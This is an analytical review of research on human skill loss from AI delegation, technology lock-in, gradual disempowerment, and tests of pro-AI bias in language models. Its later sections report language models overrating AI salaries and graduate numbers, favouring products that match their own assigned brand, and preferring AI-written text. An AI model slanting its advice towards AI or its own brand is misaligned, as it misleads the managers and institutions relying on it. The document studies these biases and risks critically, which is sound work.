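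People would still depend on the AI, which matters when it is unavailable or wrong. Suppose an AI with a skill of 0.9 failed on 5 per cent of tasks and people had to do those themselves. A person with no skill would have an average loss of about 0.06, most of it from those tasks, compared with about 0.014 for a person with a skill of 0.7. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of employers, between how good an AI's output is when it works and how often it works. The output can improve greatly while people are still needed to step in when the AI fails.

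Checking the AI's work also takes skill. A person with no skill may not notice a bad answer, and then they can't reliably compare the AI's work with their own, as the second equation requires. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites earlier research in which workers relied more on AI advice on harder tasks, where the advice was less accurate.

Heydari notes, however, that people may check a reliable AI less simply because they rarely find errors, not because they have lost the skill. In that case, rewarding them for checking could restore the effort, whereas people who have lost the skill need practice or retraining.

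### Does unused skill really disappear?

The equations assume that delegation teaches nothing and that unused skill eventually falls to zero. In one variant, Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI's output. If this learning is half as strong as decay, skill under full delegation settles at a third of the AI's level. If it is twice as strong as decay, skill settles at two thirds. This makes the low-skill outcome less bad but does not eliminate it. The two basins also appear in their simulations with random noise, several skills and other measures of loss, so the result does not depend on one exact formula.

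The model depends on skill decay, and the evidence for lasting decay is thin. Some experiments have found that people perform worse after losing access to AI, but they cover weeks or months. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, built a model in which AI can either strengthen or weaken human thinking. They call irreversible decline a hypothesis and an open empirical question.

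In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) get two stable outcomes from somewhat different equations. They acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the two outcomes or the threshold between them.

Research on calculators provides some evidence against the premise. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But a language model can often do all of a mathematics problem, while a calculator does only part of it.

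Huang and Vishnoi say that evidence against their model would include finding that early reliance makes no difference to later skill among people who started out equally skilled, or that a change in AI capability does not move the boundary as predicted. They show how to estimate the boundary from data, but their worked example uses invented figures.

### Whether freed time builds other skills

The main reply to the model is that people who delegate one task have time to get better at another. A clerk who no longer sorts routine claims might learn to investigate fraud. Heydari argues that delegation can be worthwhile if it frees people to gain more valuable expertise, and that skill at supervising AI may grow while skill at doing the task declines. On this view, a skill is most worth keeping if it is hard to relearn or replace, or especially useful when the AI fails.

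Huang and Vishnoi's two-skill version doesn't address this reply, because both skills depend on the same delegation level, so delegating one kind of task never creates more practice at another. Park and colleagues test the reply more directly by giving a person two skills and a limited amount of time. If AI takes over one skill and all the freed time goes into the other, total capability ends up modestly higher than before, but the gain lasts only while AI remains good at the first skill and poor at the second. If AI is strong at both, both skills collapse however people divide their time.

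Whether this reply holds depends on timing. If fraud investigation takes five years to learn and AI gets good at it in two, the clerk's new skill will offer little protection. If AI remains poor at it for twenty years, the clerk and the insurer both benefit. Neither model predicts which is more likely, and the answer will probably differ between jobs.

The freed time also has to go into learning. Some participants in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, expected new skills to replace the ones they were using less. Many also said they were reluctant to go back to manual work or found it difficult, and one said of reading résumés by hand, "I'm not going to read that." Two used ChatGPT to research their candidates' fields, and knew they were missing a chance to learn about those fields themselves.

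People may also need to do the work before they can supervise it. Heydari suggests that early involvement can build supervisory expertise and improve the AI through feedback, so that more delegation works well later. Delegating everything from the start could prevent that learning. The model supports similar advice, since a person with more skill can delegate more without crossing its boundary.

### What could move the boundary

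Huang and Vishnoi study three interventions, each of which enlarges the high-skill basin.

**Cutting back faster.** People reduce their use of AI more quickly when their own work turns out better than the AI's. This helps only people who are already better than the AI, and there are fewer of them when the AI is better. For everyone else, the second equation and their part of the boundary stay the same.

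Adding a penalty for delegation has the same effect as making the AI look weaker. The penalty could be extra friction, a reward for practice that people miss when they delegate, or their own concern for their future skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 per task makes people delegate as if it were 0.5, which moves the saddle from 11 per cent back to 33 per cent. That is a large penalty, about five times the AI's own loss of 0.04.

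A teacher can penalise AI work by giving a harsher score to work they identify as coming from AI. If the AI's skill is 0.8 and the teacher catches half of such work, students would delegate as if the AI's skill were about 0.65. This may suit a school, but an insurer that bought software to process claims has little reason to punish staff for using it.

Employers are more likely to require some practice. Singh and colleagues list AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that workers must handle before they get access to AI, and asking workers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. They report that Shell has early-career employees frame a problem before using AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes software that tracks junior staff's progress and sends them tasks at the edge of their ability, even if an AI could do those tasks more efficiently.

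A small amount of practice may not be enough. If a rule reserved a fifth of tasks for people and they delegated the rest, their skill would be only 0.11 under Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation. Reserving half would keep it at 0.33. Park and colleagues find that a one-fifth rule raises capability from about 0.16 to 0.31 when the AI's capability is 0.9. That is 92 per cent more, as they report, but still low. Both models treat all practice as equally useful, so well-chosen training cases might preserve more skill than these figures suggest.

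### From one person to an organisation

The model could apply to the home insurer only if s stood for the claims skill of its whole staff and x for the share of claims that software decides. Skill would then fall because clerks leave rather than because they lack practice. When the four clerks left, the insurer lost their skill immediately, though they may have forgotten nothing. If it also stops hiring trainees, its skill will decline with each retirement, even if the remaining clerks practise every day.

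The rule for delegation would also change, because a manager compares costs as well as quality. In the model, cheap software has the same effect as good software. For example, if the AI's skill is 0.5 and the savings are worth 0.16 in units of loss, the insurer would delegate as if the AI's skill were 0.7. It could therefore lose its skill at handling claims by delegating to software that does worse work than its clerks.

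The loss of skill could go unnoticed for a long time. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm in which juniors become seniors only by practising on tasks the AI cannot do. As the AI covers more tasks, juniors have fewer to learn from. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it no longer has enough senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050.

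These dates are not forecasts, since Catrinescu assumes the path of AI adoption and has no measurement of how quickly AI takes over work that depends on experience. The delay is more believable, because a firm that stops training people today still employs those it trained earlier.

Recovery would also differ between a person and an organisation. A person in Huang and Vishnoi's model whose skill had dropped to 0.1 would return to 0.5 after about three time units of working without AI, so they stay unskilled only because they keep delegating. An organisation may have no one left to teach the skill. Park and colleagues estimate that recovery takes 2.8 times as long with almost no remaining capacity to relearn as with a good deal of it, and they recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

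The insurer could instead hire experienced clerks from elsewhere, an option that an individual who has lost a skill doesn't have. Being able to hire them also gives the insurer less reason to train its own. Singh and colleagues point out that skill is portable, so part of the benefit of training goes to the worker or to another employer. In their model, one of two identical firms may invest in skill while the other draws on the shared pool of workers. If every insurer relies on others to train clerks, there may be no experienced clerks to hire.

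## Arguments about whole institutions and competition between them

When one insurer automates its claims, it can change the options open to other insurers. The software supplier gains money and data to improve its product, while colleges may train fewer claims clerks. Economists call this pattern increasing returns, meaning that each adoption of a technology raises the benefit of the next. Some technologies have the opposite property, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as it spreads because the good dam sites run out.

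### Increasing returns and the order of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled such choices in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and an article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, firms replace worn-out equipment one at a time, in random order. Each chooses between two new technologies and keeps its choice. Half of the firms naturally prefer one technology and half the other.

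In an insurance example with invented numbers, insurers could choose between software and trained clerks. High-volume insurers start with a payoff of 10 from software and 5 from clerks. Specialist insurers, whose claims are complicated, start with 5 from software and 10 from clerks. Each time an insurer adopts an option, that option's payoff rises by 2 for all later adopters, because software improves with use and a larger profession trains better clerks.

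| Insurer | Type | Payoff from software | Payoff from clerks | Choice | Software's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-volume | 10 | 5 | Software | 1 |
| 2 | Specialist | 7 | 10 | Clerks | 0 |
| 3 | High-volume | 12 | 7 | Software | 1 |
| 4 | High-volume | 14 | 7 | Software | 2 |
| 5 | High-volume | 16 | 7 | Software | 3 |
| 6 | Specialist | 13 | 12 | Software | 4 |

The sixth insurer buys software, even though the second had identical needs and chose clerks. Every later insurer also buys software, and the gap keeps growing. If three specialists had arrived first, clerks would have taken the whole market instead.

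Until one option is three ahead, the lead goes up and down like the score in a series of coin tosses. On average it takes nine insurers for one option to get that far ahead, and each option has an even chance of winning. Someone who knew all the payoffs could predict that one option would take the market, but not which one.

Arthur's firms know their payoffs exactly. If they all took advice that overrated software by 2 points, the value of one earlier adoption, software would need a lead of only two adoptions to win over the specialists, while clerks would need a lead of four to win over the high-volume insurers. Software's chance of taking the market would rise from a half to two thirds, although the real payoffs hadn't changed. A small pro-AI bias in advice could therefore matter a great deal while a market is still open, but hardly at all once either option is far ahead.

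Arthur points out that a small subsidy will not bring back an option that has already lost, while a large one may drive out the winner. He also says that two technologies can share a market if the gains from wider use level off. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did so into the 1920s, because one of them could handle a wider range of cotton. Clerks might likewise keep their jobs wherever claims are too varied for the software.

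### How often lock-in does harm

A market can lock in to the better option, so lock-in alone does not show that anything has gone wrong. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early choices have lasting effects, but the outcome is as good as any other. In the second, people come to regret the outcome, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, a better path was known and feasible, but it was not taken. Only the third is a market failure, and they argue that it requires unusual conditions.

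They use an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B's payoff grows faster. If all adopters benefit from later growth, B is better once there are more than 30 adopters. Firms that know this and expect a large market would choose B from the start. If early adopters never share in the later gains, every firm does best by waiting, so someone has to pay the first firms to adopt.

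An owner can attract adopters to the better option. Liebowitz and Margolis treat A and B as rival towns, each with one landowner, and expect 100 firms to arrive. The landowner in town B could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract them, compared with 1,450 in town A. Harmful lock-in therefore requires someone who knows enough to profit from the better option but fails to do so.

They also dispute a favourite example of lock-in, the victory of VHS video recorders over Sony's Betamax. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook Betamax within months of going on sale there because buyers preferred the longer recording time that its larger cassette allowed.

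Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior options have no empirical support in private markets, but that less is known outside them. This gap matters for governments, since a ministry that automates badly doesn't lose its citizens to a competitor. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, describes a history of railway gauges that takes a middle position. According to a review he quotes, the companies lacked perfect foresight but understood the feedback, and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred.

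Ownership may also favour AI over human workers. A software supplier can offer cheap trials to early customers and recover the cost later. Nobody owns the supply of trained clerks in the same way, so nobody has a similar reason to subsidise it. Subsidies from owners, the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on, could therefore help software win even where clerks would be better.

### Channels inside one institution

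Arthur's firms choose once, whereas a real insurer chooses again each time it sets a budget. Its earlier choices affect who makes the next choice and which options they have.

Adopting AI can influence an institution's later decisions through its staffing and budget. When an insurer replaces four clerks with software, their wages become a licence fee and an automation manager's salary, and the next budget builds on that allocation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the effect can begin before any software arrives, because firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skill, which makes the takeover more likely. Their prediction of this "anticipatory disinvestment" is plausible, but they don't measure it.

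Feedback can also arise when an institution loses its alternatives to AI. Once the insurer's clerks have gone, it may compare its software only with other software when the contract comes up for renewal. The previous section described recruiters who were reluctant to return to manual work, which is evidence of a similar effect in individuals. For organisations, the claim still rests mainly on argument and on models of lost skill.

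AI can also produce more material than people can read. If customers start using language models to write their claims, and a two-page letter becomes thirty pages with attachments, the insurer might buy AI to read them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem in supervision, with AI work too fast, large and complex for people to check without more AI. The most direct observations of this channel come from programming, where AI-written code can arrive faster than people can review it. This channel is also one of the easier ones to close, since the insurer could, for example, set a page limit.

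Finally, some people's careers will depend on the AI programme. The insurer's automation manager has a reason to propose the next project and to describe the last one favourably. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines this on a larger scale, with employees of AI companies and their suppliers forming a political bloc that defends AI and promotes further dependence on it. He compares this to the military-industrial complex, in which weapons research created firms and agencies with an interest in more of it. The comparison makes the effect plausible but doesn't show how strong it would be for AI.

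### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single organisations to the economy, culture and states. It has six steps:

1. These systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it.
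3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can spread to the rest.
6. If the losses continue together, people could become unable to influence what happens to them, or even to secure basic necessities.

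Competition can drive institutions to drop human review even if they don't prefer AI and no advice favours it. Suppose two insurers each earn 10 while people review every payout. If one drops the review, it can cut prices and earn 12 while the other earns 5. If both drop it, each earns 8. Each insurer does better by dropping the review whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 8, although they would have earned 10 by keeping it.

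This depends on the costs. If unreviewed errors were so expensive that an insurer would earn 9 by dropping the review while its competitor kept it, the insurer would have no reason to drop it. Competition rewards firms for keeping human judgement when it is profitable. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues therefore requires AI to be cheaper or better for the firm even after counting its failures, which they expect to be true of almost all work eventually.

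Competition and the loss of human participation could then strengthen each other. As firms replace workers, people earn less from work and have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to serve them. The state collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, which weakens its reasons to educate citizens or listen to them. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it may find it harder to take part in culture. Countries also compete, so a government that restricts AI on its own risks falling behind.

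Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one system to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would protect people's spending, but they would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

Some of the steps have historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. They also cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth to influence policy and culture. Neither example involves AI or shows the whole sequence.

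Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for more than a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They take this as a sign of how much the economy still depends on people, and argue that AI is different because it could replace human thought in nearly every task. A sceptic could take the same figure as evidence that new work usually appears after automation. The disagreement is about whether enough tasks will remain for which people are worth paying.

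People's incomes might not show whether they have been disempowered. In the milder version of the scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become richer while losing influence over decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest a better criterion in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. At the insurer, the question is whether the board could still have someone other than the software handle payouts.

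AI advice enters the argument when politicians start asking AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. The rest of the process could continue even if that advice were perfectly neutral.

### Policy myopia

Governments face less competition for customers, but they compete for attention and have to respond to crises. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that these pressures could also lead to the loss of human judgement. Policy myopia means favouring visible emergencies over larger problems that develop slowly. The paper concerns a future in which AI systems much more capable than today's help allocate public money.

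A ministry responsible for floods could become steadily more dependent on AI. AI systems that select news to attract attention keep the minister focused on the latest flooded town, so long-term flood defence gets less priority. The ministry's experts need three weeks to agree on how to spend emergency funds, while software produces a plan in minutes. Deliberation starts to look like a harmful delay, so the ministry delegates the planning to the software. The experts get less practice and some leave. Fewer people can then challenge the software's next plan, which makes delegation look even more sensible.

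Sahoo expresses this in an equation for human capacity, C, meaning the institution's ability to question and change AI recommendations:

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09u)

D is the share of decisions that the institution makes without human deliberation, and u is 1 in a year when its human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. If all decisions are delegated and human capacity goes unused, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year and halves in less than four years. If half of the decisions are delegated and people still exercise their judgement, it falls by 4 per cent a year and halves in about 17 years. In a second relation, delegation rises as capacity falls, which creates a feedback loop.

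The equation has no term for rebuilding capacity through hiring, training or practice, so any lasting delegation eventually wears capacity away. Sahoo says that institutions with high capacity can keep delegation under control, but under this equation they can do so only if delegation stays at zero. The model of individual skill in the previous section, by contrast, lets people learn from the work they keep. Sahoo's simulations reach a point of no return after about 18 years, or 25 with safeguards such as a formal process for challenging AI decisions. Those figures mainly reflect the assumption that capacity can only fall.

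The evidence for the rates is also weak. To support the 9 per cent loss from disuse, Sahoo cites a paper on verbal short-term memory whose title says there is "no temporal decay". Short-term memory would be a poor guide to a ministry's expertise in any case.

The verbal argument holds despite these problems, because slow work on prevention does compete with emergencies for staff and money. How far it applies depends on whether the ministry can separate the two. Delegating an urgent decision about sandbags need not weaken the people who plan flood defences for the next thirty years, provided they have their own budget. Sahoo recommends such protected budgets, along with a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions even when that is slower.

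### When official advice competes with personal AI

Institutions usually have more than one source of AI advice. An insurer may run an approved system while its managers also ask ChatGPT or Claude. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an official adviser that has to make one recommendation without knowing whether the person it advises will also consult a personal AI. The person then takes a weighted average of their own view and the advice they received.

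The adviser has a target and wants the final decision to land as close to it as possible. Its loss is the average squared distance from that target. With the best possible recommendation, the loss is

p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × G²

- p is the probability that the person consults a personal AI.
- t is the weight that the personal AI receives, relative to the person's own view and the official advice combined.
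- G is the gap between the personal AI's answer and the official target.

The term p(1 − p) is zero when nobody or everybody consults a personal AI, and the loss peaks somewhere in between. To see why, suppose the insurer wants its managers to automate 40 per cent of claims, and the managers would choose the same share themselves, but their personal AI systems recommend 60 per cent. A manager who does not consult a personal AI weighs their own view and the official system's advice equally. A manager who does consult one gives its answer half of the total weight.

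| Managers who consult a personal AI | Best official recommendation | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0 |
| 25% | 37% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 32% | 6.3 |
| 67% | 27% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 12% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

*Calculated from Liu and Sinchaisri's formulas with t = 1. The typical miss is the square root of the loss.*

When two thirds of managers consult a personal AI, the official system does best by recommending about 27 per cent, to offset the other advice. Managers who don't consult a personal AI then settle on 33 per cent, and the others settle on 47 per cent. No single recommendation can bring both groups to 40 per cent. If every manager consults a personal AI, the official system can recommend zero and they will all arrive at 40 per cent.

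The zero loss at full use means that the outcome matches the official adviser's target of 40 per cent, which is good for the insurer only if that target was right. Reaching zero loss also requires the adviser to predict what the personal AI will recommend, and managers to accept without question any advice to automate nothing. Liu and Sinchaisri show that some loss remains when the adviser can only partly predict the personal AI's recommendation.

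The model treats the share of people who consult a personal AI as given. If the insurer could choose that share, the peak at two thirds would create a tipping point. Below it, fewer consultations would usually mean smaller misses, so the insurer might discourage personal AI. Above it, the insurer could reduce the misses by getting the remaining managers to use personal AI too. A company already past the peak would then have a reason to expand AI use that is unrelated to the quality of the AI's advice. This extension is speculative, but a company could check it by comparing how its managers' decisions vary as personal AI use rises.

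Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants. People gave weight to both the official and the personal AI's advice, and kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. A simple version of the offsetting strategy reduced their average error but did not eliminate it. The results support the assumption that people blend advice, but the game did not test the peak.

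### When delegation helps the group

Some research finds that delegation has benefits that would not show up in a count of lost human decisions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which members of a group must contribute enough to reach a shared goal or risk losing their money. Groups succeeded significantly more often when participants chose or programmed a software agent to play for them, probably because the agents committed people to a plan. People may get annoyed and stop contributing when others contribute little, but an agent with fixed instructions keeps following them.

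In a model based on these experiments, people can either delegate or play for themselves, and more successful strategies spread. Delegating to a ready-made agent is the most beneficial choice in the long run, so adoption rises. Han and colleagues also describe a model of public budgeting in which artificial delegates learn the preferences of absent voters and vote on their behalf. The results were close to those with full turnout, and minority groups got what they wanted more often.

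However, gains in the group experiments were very unequal, and other studies found that people behaved less honestly when they could delegate the dishonest act to a machine. Most participants in the group experiments also said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. That counts against a simple version of the loop, in which using AI makes people want to use it more.

These agents played an experimental game on people's behalf, whereas the insurer's software replaced clerks whom the insurer might need again. The experiments show that delegation can help a group reach a shared goal, but they do not test what happens when an institution can no longer do the work itself.

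### The critics' case and the replies

Jedlička argues that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' contain only reinforcing feedback. In these accounts, AI progresses without interruption, institutions adopt it, and society slides towards disaster while people watch. He thinks they leave out most of what happens when technology threatens people's livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI.

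Resistance of this kind is a balancing loop, because if job losses create opposition and opposition leads to restrictions, each further step of adoption becomes harder than the last. Even the expectation of disempowerment could prompt such resistance and so make disempowerment less likely. Crises can also suddenly change the course of events. Before the American Civil War, US railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Jedlička adds that the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently that one global path seems unlikely.

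The lack of balancing loops in the gradual accounts is a serious gap, because a model without them will almost always predict a bad outcome. But it is harder to show that resistance will be enough than to show that it will occur. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a revolt interrupts them, and by then an institution may have lost the people it would need to reverse course.

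Kulveit and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection in 2025. They argue that people might not notice what is happening or coordinate to stop it. Apparent prosperity could hide people's loss of influence, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. They also expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest less effective. Regulation could help, in their view, but the more profit it costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. These replies explain how resistance might fail, but not why it would fail everywhere, which the claim of a global and permanent loss requires.

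Another objection is that adoption may rise because institutions correctly learn that a tool is better. If one insurer's software pays claims faster and more accurately, its competitors will notice and copy it. Each insurer that adopts the software gives the others more information about it, so adoption leads to more adoption until the remaining insurers have good reasons to keep their clerks. This process does not require biased advice, dependence or a change in what insurers want. The victory of VHS shows that buyers can choose well even when early adoption favours a rival product.

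The reply is that learning can stop too soon. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. Firms keep trying whichever option looks better and learn little more about the other, so even unbiased firms can settle on the worse one. An insurer that dismissed its clerks five years ago knows how much its software has improved, but not how well clerks with modern tools would perform. Its confidence in the software could be justified, but it could not confirm this from its own records.

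Several observations would help to separate these explanations:

| Observation | If adoption follows merit | If adoption sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decides which branches get AI first, and all have it a few years later | Early and late branches doing similar work use it about equally | Early branches still use it more |
| AI becomes more expensive or performs worse, and clerks are available to hire | Use falls to match | Use stays high |
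| A task comes up that people demonstrably do better | People keep the task | AI takes it over anyway |

None of these is conclusive alone. The insurer might keep using AI heavily after a price rise because switching back would cost more than it would save. That could be a sensible decision and still a form of lock-in. Branches that started using AI early might also have learned to use it better, so the comparison needs to include their results as well as how much they use it.

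Testing the disagreement about resistance requires evidence over a longer period. If Jedlička is right, restrictions won after strikes, elections or serious AI failures would sometimes last, and would slow adoption where they apply. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, competition would erode these restrictions, starting in the industries and countries that lose the most business by complying.

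## Tests of what AI systems advise about AI

In the previous section's example of competing technologies, advice that slightly overrated software raised the software's chance of taking an open market from a half to two thirds. Researchers have begun to measure whether language models overrate AI, which is link 1 of the loop. Many models overrate it on some kinds of question, but the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the question and its wording. Most of the tests cover related subjects, such as salaries and forecasts, rather than whether an organisation should use AI.

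### How often AI comes up

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models for their five best suggestions on investments, fields of study, careers and startups. None of the 20 questions mentioned AI; a typical one was "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" Each question was worded in five ways so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

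AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists. When it appeared, its average position was 1.23, so it usually came first. Nearly every list of fields of study or startup ideas included it, compared with 61 per cent of career lists and 41 per cent of investment lists. The lowest rate for any model was 57 per cent.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such a list. An investor in 2026 may have good reasons to put AI first. The wording of the questions probably also raised the figure. Every question asked for the top, best or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other research that found such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

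Prominence could still affect the home insurer. If the head of claims asks for five ways to cut costs and AI is listed first, she may look into it first, whether or not it is the best option.

### Salaries and graduate numbers

Trabelsi and colleagues tested for bias using questions with recorded answers. From records that US employers file when they want to hire foreign workers, they matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs by year, occupation, state, industry, hours and pay level. They then had each model estimate each job's annual salary from its title and a few other details.

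The models overestimated salaries by 11.0 per cent for AI jobs and by 3.5 per cent for the matched jobs. The gap was in the same direction for all 11 models and ranged from about 5 to 19 percentage points.

In a follow-up with 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers swapped the titles and kept every other detail the same. An AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2 per cent on average. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7 per cent more than the jobs they were paired with. The models therefore overestimated how much more the AI jobs paid.

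However, the benchmark may understate AI salaries because it uses the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation in a particular area, and employers may pay more than that. If AI specialists earn more than others in the same occupation, the standard rate would miss some of that premium. Part of the apparent bias could then reflect accurate knowledge of the job market.

The third experiment avoids this problem because it uses counts of real graduates. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes awarded in a year, and did the same for matched programmes in neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. They overestimated the AI programmes by about 28 per cent more than the matched ones. With a gap of that size, a model that correctly estimated 10 graduates for a computing programme would estimate about 13 for an AI programme that also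 had 10. General enthusiasm for technology cannot easily explain this gap, since both groups of programmes teach computing.

The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 46 per cent. The gap was only about 15 per cent among programmes with a record from the previous year, which the models could use as a guide. This may be because models rely on general expectations about AI when they have few facts. An insurer considering its first AI purchase would have few facts, because it has no record of how the software performs on its own claims.

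The models in these tests could not search the web, and the researchers turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning where possible. An assistant that could search the web and reason step by step might make smaller errors.

An estimate that is too favourable to AI does not always lead to advice that favours AI. Overestimating AI salaries makes the field look more attractive to a student choosing a career, but it also makes automation look more expensive to an insurer that wants to hire an automation manager.

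### Choosing between an algorithm and a human expert

A more direct test is to have a model choose who should do a task. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) did this in two ways with eight models available in mid-2024.

First, the models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, including recommending music and flying a plane. All eight gave the human expert a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points.

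Then they showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with what had happened in each case. The models had to bet $100 on one of the two for the next prediction. One predictor had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the human and the algorithm were equally likely to be the better one. A model that always bet on the better record would have chosen the algorithm half of the time. The models chose it about 70 per cent of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53 per cent of the time and the human 35 per cent, and expressed no preference in the remaining cases.

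The same models thus tended to favour people when asked about trust, but to favour algorithms when asked to choose between the two. The head of claims might have received one piece of advice if she asked whether software was trustworthy, and the opposite advice if she pasted in its error record next to the clerks'.

Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. This time the average trust ratings were close to neutral, and the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the earlier models had. They also bet on the better predictor more reliably. Their bets still leaned slightly towards the algorithm, but the effect was of borderline statistical significance.

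A bias measured in one generation of models may therefore disappear or reverse in the next. The improved betting is encouraging, but it helps only organisations with good records of both options. The insurer would lack such records before its first purchase and again a few years after its clerks had left.

Small changes in description mattered too. In the 2024 tests, the models expressed more trust in an "expert algorithm" than in a plain "algorithm", and less in an "LLM agent" (a language model that carries out tasks). A supplier might be able to get AI systems to advise customers more favorably about its product just by choosing the right name for it.

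### A model's own brand and AI-written text

Language models can also favour products that share their name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match the names of rival AI systems to positive and negative words. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Google's Gemini in 98 per cent of its answers, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

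The preference disappeared when the researchers used the same model through the developer interface (API), where no hidden instructions identified it as ChatGPT. Adding one line with that information brought the preference back to 94 per cent. When the line instead identified GPT-4o as Gemini, the model favoured Gemini almost every time.

The researchers then posed as managers who wanted advice on AI products. In one scenario, a hospital was considering a medical chatbot, and the model rated the chatbot's safety on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 4.8 to a chatbot built on GPT and 4.6 to one built on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave 4.6 to the GPT chatbot and 5.1 to the Gemini one. A similar scenario involved a software firm and a security product. In 12 of 16 comparisons across both scenarios, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave significantly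 higher ratings to the product that matched their assigned identity. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased made little difference.

These differences are small, so they would matter most when two products are close in quality. The tests also didn't cover whether to use AI at all, because every option was an AI product. Self-preference could become important once the insurer has lost its clerks and compares its software only with other software. A language model might then favour a product built on itself, which would help one supplier keep the contract without increasing the insurer's total use of AI.

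Some language models also favour text written by language models, according to *AI–AI bias*, a 2025 paper by Laurito and colleagues that Trabelsi and colleagues cite. The preference concerns who wrote a text, not what it recommends, but it could still affect AI adoption indirectly. Suppose a software supplier uses AI to write its proposal, while the clerks write their own case for keeping their jobs. If a manager asks a language model to compare the two documents, it might favour the supplier's because of its style.

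### Favouring what is already in place

Status quo bias means favouring an option because it is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested for it in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). In one of their dilemmas, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1 per cent. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that one chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it.

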